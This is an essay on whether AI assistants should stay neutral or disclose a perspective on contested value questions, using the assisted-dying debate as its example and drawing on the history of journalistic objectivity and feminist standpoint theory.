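# Should AI assistants aim at neutrality or disclose a perspective on contested value questions?

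## The choice between a neutral answer and a stated view

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions from the public on almost any subject, including abortion, immigration, the existence of God and what makes an action wrong. Many of these are contested value questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, even where they agree on the facts. A company that builds an assistant can have it aim at neutrality, answering without favouring any position, or disclose a perspective, telling the reader which view or values shape an answer so that the reader can allow for them. Journalists faced a similar choice long before AI assistants existed.

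This section uses the question "Should assisted dying be legal?" as its example. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to legalise it in England and Wales. The bill would have let adults whom doctors expected to die within six months ask for help to end their lives, provided two doctors and a panel of experts agreed. An almost identical bill had passed the year before by 23 votes, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

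### Four answers to one question

An assistant can refuse:

> I can't help with whether assisted dying should be legal, because it is a sensitive political and moral topic. You may want to look at other sources.

When an assistant refuses to answer, the user knows immediately that it won't help, and nobody can accuse the wording of taking a side. But the user also gets no information, not even plain facts such as what the law currently allows. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refusal can keep people from learning their rights. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in AI ethics, reports that the same team tested nine language models on 7,314 political queries and gave refusals a perfect score for safety but a poor one for usefulness.

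A balanced answer sets out the main positions fairly and endorses none:

> Supporters of assisted dying argue that dying adults should control how their lives end, that palliative care cannot relieve all suffering, and that a ban drives some people to travel abroad to die. Opponents argue that doctors should never help to end a life, that ill or disabled people may feel pressure to ask for death, and that doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left. Australia, Belgium and Spain allow it under different rules. The answer depends largely on how you weigh personal choice against the protection of people at risk.

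Here the user gets arguments, some facts and a hint about where the disagreement lies, but no judgement about which arguments are better. The answer also doesn't show how the assistant chose these six arguments out of dozens, or why it put the supporters first.

The next answer shows reticence: it declines to state a view on a disputed matter without denying that there is one. (Whether a language model holds opinions as people do is a separate puzzle. A model's "view" here means the position it would give if nothing held it back.)

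> I lean one way on this, but I'd rather not say which. The decision is for you and your fellow citizens, and I talk with a great many of them. I'm happy to test whichever arguments you find convincing.

Admitting to a lean without stating it is franker than giving a balanced answer, which a reader could easily take as a sign that no lean exists. But the user learns only that the assistant has a lean, not its direction. People in office sometimes make a similar choice. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote on the bill, saying he did not want to "unduly influence the debate", the Associated Press reported.

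Finally, an assistant can state a view, with its reasons and the best opposing case:

> I think it should be legal for adults who are close to death and who ask repeatedly. I give great weight to people's control over their own lives, and I think careful checks can catch most cases of pressure. The best argument against my view is that a legal option affects everyone who is seriously ill. Some will ask because they feel they are a burden, and no panel can reliably detect that. Opposing it makes sense if protecting those people matters more to you than giving others the choice.

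An answer in the same form could reach the opposite conclusion. The user gets a position to argue with, and can see which value the conclusion depends on and what would follow from rejecting that value. But the user loses the chance to think the question through before hearing the assistant's view. Disclosure also does not remove the assistant's influence. Fisher and colleagues warn that an answer labelled as one-sided can still cause harm.

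### Where a model's lean comes from

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers build the model by running it on enormous amounts of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. They then train it further on judgements of its draft answers, often from human raters, so that it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer the raters prefer.

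Both stages can produce a lean, a systematic tendency for the model's answers to favour one side. If most of the writing about assisted dying in the training text comes from campaigners for it, or if raters prefer answers about compassion and choice to answers about the sanctity of life, the finished model will tend to reproduce that imbalance. Fisher and colleagues note that such bias is often unintentional. They add that, because a model's output is partly random, even a model that is neutral on average can sometimes give a slanted answer.

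Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should act, and use it in training. If a rule calls for presenting two sides on controversial topics, somebody still has to decide which topics are controversial, and that decision can favour one camp. The developer's own wishes can affect a model's answers more directly. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 election. Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, and the researchers connected this with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own outlook.

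Many people reach a model through an operator, a business that builds its own product on top of the model. Operators steer the model with a system prompt, which Fortune (2025) describes as its "always-on instructions". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default that operators can switch off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. A hospice, a church and a campaign group could therefore use the same model to offer the public assistants that handle assisted dying quite differently.

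The user also shapes the answer. Someone who asks about "killing the terminally ill" has already chosen some of the reply's vocabulary. Earlier conversations may also matter, since many assistants now remember them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules now explain how memories should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Tameez's Nieman Lab report on the audit, also titled *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), says that outright endorsements of a candidate were rare with memory on or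 off (two in 576 answers to requests for voting advice), but that the answers with memory on differed significantly in structure. Two people who type identical words may therefore get different answers, which complicates any claim that an assistant treats everyone alike.

### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

The question "Should assisted dying be legal?" contains several others. One is how accurately doctors can tell that a patient has less than six months to live, a question of fact that records of past predictions and deaths could settle. During the Commons debate, Zubir Ahmed, a lawmaker and cancer surgeon, said that his own six-month prognoses were wrong as often as they were right. Another question is whether it is ever right to help a person to die, which is a matter of value. Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the bill "wrong in principle", a claim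 that no study of prognoses could confirm or refute.

Most of the public argument mixes questions of fact and value. Opponents said that the bill lacked safeguards against the coercion of vulnerable people. Whether the safeguards are good enough depends partly on how often coercion would happen, which is a factual question, though a hard one to study in advance. It also depends on how much coercion a society should accept in return for giving other people a choice, which is a value question. Two people who agree on every expected number can therefore still disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough.

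Even-handedness suits questions of value better than questions of fact. An assistant that gives two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one creates a false balance. If good data showed that doctors' prognoses were unreliable, an answer that presented their reliability as unsettled would mislead the reader. The assistant could state that the prognoses were unreliable and still take no side on whether the law should change.

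### Neutral in intention, in wording or in effect

Political philosophers have long argued about what neutrality demands of governments, particularly towards religions and ways of life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes a state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the effects it can expect from that policy. One can ask for neutrality in each, and a state can meet one of these demands while failing another. For example, legislators who have no idea whether any religion is true might establish the majority's church because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their policy favours one creed even though they do not intend to promote it.

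An AI assistant's neutrality can likewise be judged by the intention of the people who build and instruct it, the wording of its answer, and the answer's effect on what readers come to think. An answer about assisted dying, for example, can be neutral in one of these respects but not in another.

A developer may want to favour neither side and still fail on wording, because each ordinary name for the practice is associated with one side. Supporters say "assisted dying" and opponents say "assisted suicide". On the day of the vote, Humanists UK's *Assisted Dying Bill narrowly fails* (2026) and LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) described the same event in these different terms. The bill's official title, the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, avoids both. The example question uses the supporters' term, and so would any assistant that repeated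 its wording.

Balanced wording can also serve a partisan purpose that readers cannot detect from the text. An operator who wants to keep the present ban might require carefully balanced answers, believing that readers left in doubt will prefer the current law.

Neutrality of effect is harder still to achieve. Suppose most readers of the balanced answer above have heard a great deal about personal choice but almost nothing about mistaken prognoses. Only the opponents' arguments will be new to them, so more readers will probably move against legalisation than towards it. The developer could prevent this only by trimming the unfamiliar arguments, which would make the wording unfair. *Embracing Contradiction* notes that the philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible for a state, because its educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate. Staying silent doesn't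 solve the problem either. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side, which on assisted dying in England and Wales is the side that wants to keep the current law.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) notes that outsiders can rarely verify intentions and that effects are difficult to measure. Wording is easier to check, because anyone with a transcript can compare the terms used for each side, the space each receives and the order in which they appear. But a transcript provides no neutral point for comparison. Stanford HAI also observes that moderate opinions are themselves political positions. By that reasoning, the five models near the middle of Swedish politics still had a political position.

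### The view from nowhere

The hope for a neutral answer draws on an older idea of detachment, best known by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere". In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), a series of lectures, Nagel describes how people become more objective by stepping back from their view of something and forming a new conception of the world that includes that view. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new conception can correct or confirm, and they can repeat the step. Physics progressed this way, by setting aside how things look and smell to humans. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asks how anyone can combine this standpoint, "nowhere in particular", with the life of a particular person. He thinks the two can never be fully combined, because some of reality, above all conscious experience, is easier to understand from a less detached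 position. Williams, in *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of the book, explains that objectivity in this sense is a style of understanding and does not sort things into objective and subjective ones. Stepping back from one's perceptions leads to new beliefs, but in ethics, stepping back from one's wishes leads, if anywhere, to new values. Nagel's detached thinker can therefore take sides, as when someone sets aside a personal fear of death to think about assisted dying and still reaches firm judgements about how much pain matters. The press critic Jay Rosen later used the phrase in a different sense, to criticise journalists who claim authority by having no position.

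### The case for each approach

The best argument for neutrality is scale. A doctor or priest with firm opinions on assisted dying reaches few people, and other advisers disagree with them. A widely used model with a stated opinion would favor the same side in every conversation, on an issue so evenly divided that nine lawmakers changing sides would have reversed the Commons vote, and no electorate gave its developer that role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and that it is hard to know which viewpoint is best.

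Those who favour disclosure can accept all of this and reply that the push exists even when the assistant states no view. An assistant can pick up a leaning from its training text, raters, rules, operator or user, and a balanced answer makes that leaning harder to see. Readers can argue with a value or discount it only if it is stated. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's current rules, which warn that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. An opinion offered openly, with the reasons for rejecting it, is at least not private. A woman whose father is dying may also want an adviser who will commit to a view.

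The cases for disclosure and neutrality each have a weakness that argument alone cannot resolve. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so assistants that state their opinions might just attract users who already agree with them. Disclosure also helps only if the stated perspective actually shaped the answer and readers who know about a lean correct for it. The case for neutrality depends on whether an answer that appears balanced leaves readers freer to decide than one that admits its slant.

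## How newspapers came to aim at neutrality, and why critics asked for disclosure

American newspapers have tried both disclosure and neutrality. For most of the nineteenth century they openly supported a party, and in the twentieth most promised not to. Journalists still argue about whether anyone can keep that promise, and whether readers would be better off if reporters said what they believed.

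### From party papers to neutral ones

The earliest printers avoided quarrels because they were bad for trade. Benjamin Franklin, who printed the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, wrote in 1731 that both sides of a dispute deserve a hearing, and that printers therefore served every writer who paid. Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, regards this as prudence and not yet as a moral rule. Franklin's paper seldom had to apply the policy, since only 34 of 1,900 sampled items from 1728 to 1765 touched on politics in Philadelphia or Pennsylvania. The conflict with Britain then made neutrality more troublesome for a printer than taking sides. In 1787 and 1788, while the states debated the new Constitution, a few newspapers tried to report both camps, but they gave up after supporters of the Constitution cancelled their subscriptions.

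Party papers slanted their news as well as their editorials. In the 1890s a typical Republican paper described its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often left out Democratic ones. Few readers can have been misled about where such a paper stood, so the party press was in effect an early system of disclosed perspectives. Fuller writes in *News Values* that people knew what they would find in their newspapers when they bought them, and that most of them probably wanted the slant.

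The partisan press had admirers even after it declined. Joseph Cannon, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, recalled in a 1927 book that papers friendly to the government used to record its achievements while opposition papers exposed its failures. He complained that the independent papers that replaced them were more interested in a congressman's whiskers. But Cannon's system informs only those who read both kinds of paper. Lippmann (1920), in *Liberty and the News*, had already rejected it, arguing that no community could be content to learn the truth about Democrats from Republican papers and the truth about Republicans from Democratic ones.

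Newspapers moved toward neutrality slowly. When Adolph Ochs took over the *New York Times* in 1896, he promised to give the news "without fear or favor". In his next paragraph, as Schudson points out, he committed the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government, and he marched in a parade for a presidential ticket.

### Why the change came

An old explanation for newspapers' neutrality is the telegraph. News agencies such as the Associated Press left opinion out because they sent the same report to papers of every party, and the papers' own reporters copied the style. Donald Shaw tested this on Wisconsin newspapers' coverage of presidential campaigns between 1852 and 1916. He found that bias fell sharply from 1880 to 1884, as the share of stories that came by wire rose from 47 to 89 per cent. Schudson is unconvinced, because the wire share had already risen from zero to 47 per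 cent without any fall in bias, and because 1884 was an unusual year in which several leading Republican papers deserted their party's candidate.

Another explanation is that a paper favouring neither party can sell to the voters of both. This commercial argument works better for the 1920s, when rival papers began to merge in large numbers, than for the decades before. Between 1880 and 1920, daily readership grew from 3.5 million to 33 million, enough to make many styles of journalism profitable, and the papers with the largest circulations were strident partisans. Streckfuss (1990) reports in *Objectivity In Journalism* that the share of American cities with only one daily rose from about 55 per cent to 71.5 per cent in the 1920s. The editor of a merged Republican and Democratic paper needed some substitute for partisanship.

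Schudson's main objection is that the telegraph and the pursuit of profit could explain why neutral reporting became a habit, but not why journalists made it a moral obligation. Most people like ice cream, he remarks, but nobody thinks worse of those who don't. He argues instead that reporters came to see themselves as a profession and wanted to defend it. By the 1880s they had their own clubs and techniques, including the interview. Meanwhile, political reformers were teaching voters to distrust party loyalty, and states replaced the tickets handed out by parties with an official ballot listing every candidate.

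The First World War made neutrality more urgent for journalists. Woodrow Wilson's government had used public relations to build support for the war, and by 1920, according to one critic of the press, Washington had nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda". Journalists wanted to show that they were not press agents. At its first convention, in the early 1920s, the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code which said that news reports should be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". Editors also used the rule to keep junior reporters in check. In the 1930s publishers used it against the reporters' union, asking how a union member could be objective.

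This account fits the dates best, since newspapers were still blatantly partisan in 1900, a generation after the wires reached them. It also makes objectivity look less inevitable. Anderson and Schudson (2019), in *Objectivity, Professionalism, and Truth Seeking*, cite a survey in which German and Italian journalists on national newspapers said their own politics were close to their paper's editorial line. They add that journalists in much of northern Europe have firm professional standards and still intervene openly in politics.

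### A method for people with opinions

In August 1920 Lippmann and his colleague Charles Merz published an analysis of more than 3,000 *New York Times* articles about the Russian Revolution. The newspaper had reported 91 times that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to. Lippmann and Merz concluded that the reporters and editors had seen "not what was, but what men wished to see". Kennedy repeated that line as a warning in *And that's the way it isn't* in 2023, while Western journalists tried to guess the outcome of Yevgeny Prigozhin's rebellion in Russia.

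Lippmann expected reporters to go on having wishes of their own, so in *Liberty and the News* he proposed to train them in the habits of scientists, such as giving a statement no more credence than it deserves and remembering that one has seen only part of an event. He thought a society as diverse as America could hope for "unity of method, rather than of aim". Good intentions were not enough, because a well-meaning amateur may not know how to do the job well. Streckfuss searched the textbooks, ethics codes and editors' conferences of the 1920s for early uses of the word "objective", and concludes that the people who introduced it, like Lippmann, wanted a rigorous procedure because they had stopped believing that human beings could be objective.

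Lippmann also asked for disclosure, but of where a story came from rather than what its writer believed about the issue. He thought readers should know the names of a periodical's whole staff, and whether an item came from a reporter, a news agency or a press bureau. He wanted the law to punish false documentation.

The demanding version of objectivity, a discipline for finding things out, gave way to a rule about wording. Streckfuss quotes a 1935 textbook that defines objectivity as reporters keeping "themselves and their opinions out of their stories" and explains that readers are likely to belong to all parties. The Arts Fuse's *Walter Lippmann and the Need for Reliable News* quotes Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, who think the concept became so mangled that people now use the word for the fault it was supposed to correct.

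Even the original version has a limit when a dispute is about values. Lippmann expected many apparently insoluble disputes to lose their importance once people had reliable facts. That may be true of a dispute about whether a government is about to fall, but not of one that depends on values, as the dispute over assisted dying partly does.

### Routines that protect the reporter

In a newsroom, objectivity is mostly a set of routines. Reporters attribute claims to named people, quote both sides and put opinions inside quotation marks. Editorials and columns have their own pages. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched journalists at a metropolitan daily follow these routines and asked what purpose they served. Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese translation of her essay "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", gives the example of a senator who says that the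 Soviet Union is ahead of the United States in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check the claim before the presses start, but even if it is false, it is a fact that the senator made it.

If the senator is a Democrat and the president a Republican, printing the claim alone will seem to favour the Democrats. So the reporter calls the Republican defence secretary, who denies it. The paper prints both statements and lets readers decide who is right. Over the next few days, a committee chairman, a peace campaigner and a presidential spokesman may add their own claims. Readers then have five claims and no way to check any of them.

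Reporters can even use quotation marks to express their own opinions. Tuchman describes a reporter who thought a federal prosecutor had been rude to a delegation, and who questioned a priest until the priest used the word. The reporter later explained that this avoided having to call the prosecutor rude in the reporter's own words. In another case, an editor had visited an unheated building and seen that nobody was repairing the boiler, although the landlord claimed someone was. The editor's superior still wanted quotes from more tenants before he would run the story, because he had already had too much trouble.

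The trouble he had in mind included libel suits. Reporters also face deadlines, and a long chain of editors can reprimand them. A reporter who has followed the routines can cite them in answer to any of these critics, which Tuchman compares to a peasant wearing garlic against evil spirits. She calls the routines rituals because they have little to do with their supposed purpose of finding out what is true, though she allows that a ritual may be the best method anyone has. Her evidence comes from watching journalists at work, so it explains why they value the routines but cannot show how much less accurate their stories would be without them. An AI developer might likewise value balanced answers as a defense against criticism, and the answers might still be good.

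A two-sided story also has to put one side first. Tuchman notes that an accusation tends to come first, where more people read it, because it is bigger news than a denial. Senator Joseph McCarthy was skilled at exploiting this.

### Where neutrality applies

Reporters do not give both sides of everything. The media scholar Daniel Hallin explained this pattern in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of how American journalists covered Vietnam. According to a *Los Angeles Times* review, he examined the *New York Times* from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of network evening news from August 1965 to January 1973. Hallin found the press remarkably docile, contrary to the popular legend that it undermined the government.

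His model is a small circle inside a larger one. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, which holds ideas journalists think so plainly true that they feel no need to present an opposing view. Schudson puts a city's home team there, since local sports reporters openly want it to win. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and there journalists aim at objectivity and balance. Everything outside is the sphere of deviance, which holds views that journalists ignore or expose as unacceptable.

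Hallin defined the middle sphere by what the "major established actors" of American politics recognise as an issue. A position that neither party holds can therefore fall outside it, even if many citizens hold that position. In *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), published on his blog PressThink, the press critic Jay Rosen called Hallin's diagram the most useful he had found for understanding American journalism and its hidden politics. He argued that journalists decide every day which sphere a view belongs in and hardly notice that the decision is political. He thought the internet was weakening their power to decide this, because readers who had once been isolated from one another could now compare their views.

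Hallin was less hopeful. In a reply that USC's Center on Communication Leadership reprinted, he doubted that the internet was any closer to real public opinion than the mainstream media, and said that in many ways he would like journalists to have a stronger role as an independent source. The sorting itself seems unavoidable. An assistant that gives two sides on assisted dying and one on slavery is also sorting questions, and very few people would want it to give two sides on slavery.

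### When balance misleads

Problems arise when journalists put a question in the wrong sphere. *Without Fear or Favor*, Time's profile of the *New York Times*, complained that the paper considered its job done once it had given both sides, or at least two versions, and that this sometimes left readers with "a completely wrong impression". Theodore Glasser, in *Objectivity Precludes Responsibility*, blamed the conventions of objectivity, which let reporters present conflicting claims as fact whether or not they are valid.

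*Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, is the best-known measurement of false balance. The Boykoffs took a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002, and coded how each treated the human contribution to warming. Nearly 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural variation explains everything. About 35 per cent mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, as the scientific consensus did. The balanced articles could have quoted everyone accurately and still given a wrong overall picture. In a follow-up covering 2003 to 2006, Maxwell Boykoff found that American coverage had moved closer to the consensus in 2005 and 2006, which suggests that newspapers can correct false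 balance without giving up neutrality.

The Boykoffs could call this bias because climate scientists had supplied a standard to compare the articles with, but nobody can supply such a standard for the question of whether assisted dying is wrong.

Neutral reporting has also failed on questions of value. The historian David Mindich studied how leading newspapers, especially the *New York Times*, reported lynchings in the 1890s. The papers described the killings with detachment and set the mob's violence against the victim's alleged crimes. In Hallin's terms, their editors had placed lynching in the sphere of legitimate controversy, a moral mistake that an editor can make while following the rules of balance perfectly.

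### The view from nowhere and the case for transparency

Rosen, who taught journalism at New York University, gave the objection its most familiar name by borrowing Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere". In a 2010 post on PressThink, he described this stance as an attempt to win trust. Journalists advertise that they have no view, often by taking a position halfway between two opposed camps, and call that position impartial. This gives them a ready defence against charges of bias and lets them claim an authority that people who admit to a position supposedly lack.

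Rosen objected to treating a journalist's lack of a declared view as a reason to believe the reporting. He did not object to checking facts, or to the effort Nagel described to see past one's own perspective. He wanted journalists to disclose their perspective and show how they knew what they reported, so that readers could make allowances. He thought readers were already finding this approach more trustworthy, and researchers have since tested that claim in experiments.

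Disclosure could become a formality, as Lippmann's objectivity did. A reporter who adds "I vote Democratic" to every article tells readers something true, but not whether or how those politics affected the article. If newspapers required such a line, it would soon protect reporters from complaints, much as quoting both sides does.

Most American news organisations have preferred reticence. Greenberg's *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism* begins with Emily Wilder, a 22-year-old who posted on Twitter about fighting between Israel and Hamas in 2021, just after the Associated Press hired her. The agency forbids employees to express political opinions in public, and it dismissed her even though she did not cover the Middle East. Schudson's *Reluctant Stewards* (2013) offers a more democratic reason for reticence than fear of complaints: journalists resist acting as moral guides because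 they think citizens in a democracy should guide themselves.

### Lowery's argument and the replies

In June 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the reporter Wesley Lowery published the essay "A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists" in the *New York Times*. Lowery argued that American newsrooms had treated the outlook of the white editors who ran them as neutral, and that those editors had tried not to upset white readers. In his view no journalistic process is objective, because journalists must use judgement to choose which stories to cover, whom to quote and which words to print. He wanted newsrooms to stop policing whether journalists appeared objective, and to call racist language racist when the evidence supported it.

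The pledge he proposed in its place is less radical than his critics sometimes suggest, and Lippmann could have agreed to most of it. Reporters would promise to be accurate, to seek out people they were inclined to disagree with, and to ask hard questions of those they agreed with.

The argument returned in 2023. Leonard Downie, a former editor of the *Washington Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 news leaders and others for a report called *Beyond Objectivity*, and found that many considered the word "objectivity" outdated. Martin Baron, who had been Lowery's editor at the *Post*, replied in the *Post* in March. He wrote that objectivity meant recognising one's preconceptions and investigating in spite of them, as people expect judges and doctors to do, and that it had never meant neutrality or false balance. In May A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher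 of the *New York Times*, defended much the same ideal but preferred to call it independence, by which he meant a willingness to follow the facts even when they led away from one's assumptions.

Both camps accept that reporters are biased and that method should restrain them. They disagree about whether reporters should also keep their opinions private, and about who decides which questions have two respectable sides. Lowery's point about who decides is harder for Baron to answer, because a careful method of investigation starts only after someone has chosen what to investigate. The old ideal may no longer govern newsrooms. Schudson, in *The Revolution in News That Nobody Named*, argues that reporting changed fundamentally from the late 1960s, and that people who discussed objectivity in 2020 as journalism's guiding ideal were mistaken.

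Events at the *Washington Post* have since shown that people judge a policy partly by who announces it. In October 2024, days before the presidential election, the paper said it would no longer endorse candidates, though its staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. Jeff Bezos, the owner, said that endorsements create a perception of bias, but many critics suspected him of wanting to please Donald Trump. NPR reported that more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled within days. In February 2025 Bezos did nearly the opposite, announcing that the opinion pages would support personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications.

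### How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

Bezos could send opposing views elsewhere because newspaper readers know which pages contain argument, and another paper may publish a reply. AI assistants have competitors too, but someone who asks one a question usually sees a single answer, with facts and judgements in the same voice. Cannon's party press also relied on rivals reading and attacking each other's work, which they can't do when the work is a private conversation with an assistant.

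Newspapers also print much the same text for everyone, so the Boykoffs could sample 636 articles from an archive, and anyone who doubted them could look up the same articles. Princeton's researchers had to recruit users to learn what ChatGPT was telling people about the 2026 midterms. Readers who never see each other's answers cannot compare where an assistant draws Hallin's circles, which also works against Rosen's hopes for the internet. CJR's *Jay Rosen on the Digital Revolution That Wasn’t* (2025), an interview with him, observes in its introduction that people interact less with one another online than they did, and that the public is "once again the audience". Hallin's circles also differ from country to country, although one assistant may serve them all.

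A byline gives readers a person to look up and editors a person to correct or dismiss. A reporter who wants to disclose a perspective can start from their own life and convictions. A model's lean has no single origin of that kind, and its developer may not know the direction of the lean without measuring it. When a reporter attributes a statement to a senator, the senator can complain about being misquoted. But when an assistant writes "supporters argue", it often quotes nobody in particular, so readers can't check the attribution as they could with the routine that Tuchman described.

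In other ways an assistant has the advantage over a newspaper. A newspaper story has a fixed length, and its readers can't question it. Someone who finds an assistant's answer one-sided can ask for the best opposing case, or for the evidence behind a sentence, and get it in seconds. Unlike a press critic studying a reporter, testers can put the same question to a model a thousand times, or send it paired prompts (two requests that are identical except for the political side they take), and compare the replies.

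## Standpoint theory and its critics

Wesley Lowery complained that newsrooms treated the outlook of their white editors as neutral. Feminist philosophers and sociologists have made a similar complaint about science since the 1970s. Their work became known as standpoint theory, the view that social position affects what people can know, and that some positions can give an advantage in knowing some things. The theory offers a detailed argument for asking a source to disclose its perspective. But standpoint theorists had human researchers in mind, so the argument has to be applied carefully to an AI assistant that answers questions about abortion.

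### Hartsock, Haraway and Harding

The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács made a similar claim about factory workers, and the American political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted it to women. In *The Feminist Standpoint*, a reprint of a 1983 essay, Hartsock (2020) argues that women's lives differ systematically from men's because of how societies divide work between the sexes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, Hartsock reasoned that because women look after the needs of everyone in a household, they are better placed to see where a male-dominated society fails to meet those needs, while men can overlook these failures. She thought this experience was only the start of a standpoint, because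 people harmed by a system still have to organise and think together before they understand how it works.

*The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, quotes Lukács's warning that moving his argument from workers to any other group would create "a new conceptual mythology". He believed that workers had special insight because they had to work or die. The post allows that Hartsock may have proved him wrong. Still, anyone who claims that a group has special insight has to say which feature of its position produces it.

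In *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) attacked a style of authority that she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples was a book marking the hundredth anniversary of the National Geographic Society, in which consecutive chapters showed the outer planets and cells inside the human body in full colour. People and instruments had assembled the pictures from digital signals and radiation that no human eye detects, but the book presented them as if the reader were looking straight at the objects. Haraway argued that every eye, whether a dog's, a spy satellite's or a scientist's, picks up some things and misses others. In her view, observers become objective by admitting that they see from a limited position and by answering for what they report from it. Her target was closer to the authority that Rosen later criticised in journalists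 than to Nagel's exercise of stepping back from one's own view.

Haraway was equally critical of relativism, which treats all positions as equal, and called it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She also did not think that oppressed people automatically see clearly. She wrote that seeing from below takes skill, and that the standpoints of the oppressed need criticism like any others.

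In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher of science Sandra Harding (1993) tries to explain why scientists overlooked so much sexist bias in biology and the social sciences. She starts with how scientists normally remove bias, which is to have several teams repeat an experiment. Values that differ between the teams show up as differences in their results, and the scientists can correct for them. But repeating the experiment doesn't reveal values that every team shares. If the whole profession consists of people who benefit from sexism, its members are unlikely to notice sexist assumptions, however carefully they work. The usual checks also begin too late, because scientists use them to test hypotheses and not to examine who chose the problem.

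Harding therefore considers ordinary objectivity too weak. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to study themselves and their community as critically as they study anything else, and to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better women do it, the more natural it seems. A sociologist who starts from that work will ask why it falls to women and how this affects the economy and the state. Harding holds that marginalised lives provide the problems but not the solutions, which may lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of policymakers. Harding (1995) adds in *Strong objectivity* that neutrality becomes an obstacle to objectivity when distorting interests have already shaped a research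 project.

### Three claims that need separating

Philosophers now usually divide standpoint theory into three claims, which Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, sets out:

- **Situated knowledge:** social position shapes and limits what people know.
- **Advantage:** some positions, usually those of subordinated groups, offer a better view of certain subjects.
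- **Achievement:** people gain a standpoint through political or intellectual struggle, and do not receive it with their identity.

The claim about situated knowledge is the easiest to accept. Milanovich points out that night-shift workers in Seattle and Kansas City, whatever their race or sex, share a social position that includes sleeping during the day and finding coffee shops closed. Modest versions of the advantage claim are also uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mechanics, who know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. Standpoint theorists go further by claiming such an advantage on politically disputed subjects.

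The achievement claim has caused the sharpest recent dispute. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2024 that it lets educated people decide in advance what the marginalised ought to think. He would define a group's standpoint as whatever would win a vote among its affected members. Milanovich replies that members of an oppressed group may have absorbed the very ideas that justify their position, and that a vote would simply record those ideas. Each proposal has a practical drawback. A survey could estimate Bright's vote, but might miss what critical reflection would reveal. Milanovich's standard requires someone to judge who has reflected enough, and Milanovich acknowledges that theorists do not agree on a method.

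### If every view is partial, why prefer one?

Feminist critics fault scientists for bias, yet also hold that nobody is free of it, which leaves them needing a standard for judging one biased view better than another. The philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the bias paradox in 1993. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that anyone who gives up the ideal of complete impartiality faces it. A developer who admitted that its model had a lean and defended the lean as a good one would face it too.

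Harding replies that rejecting a view from nowhere does not make all views equal. For example, scientists once claimed that studying mathematics made women's wombs wander, and this claim is not as true as its denial. In *Bias Paradox*, Engqvist (2020) also denies that standpoint theory contradicts itself. Two witnesses can each see only part of an accident, and one can still see more than the other. Antony's own answer, in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), is that a bias is bad only when it operates in the wrong context.

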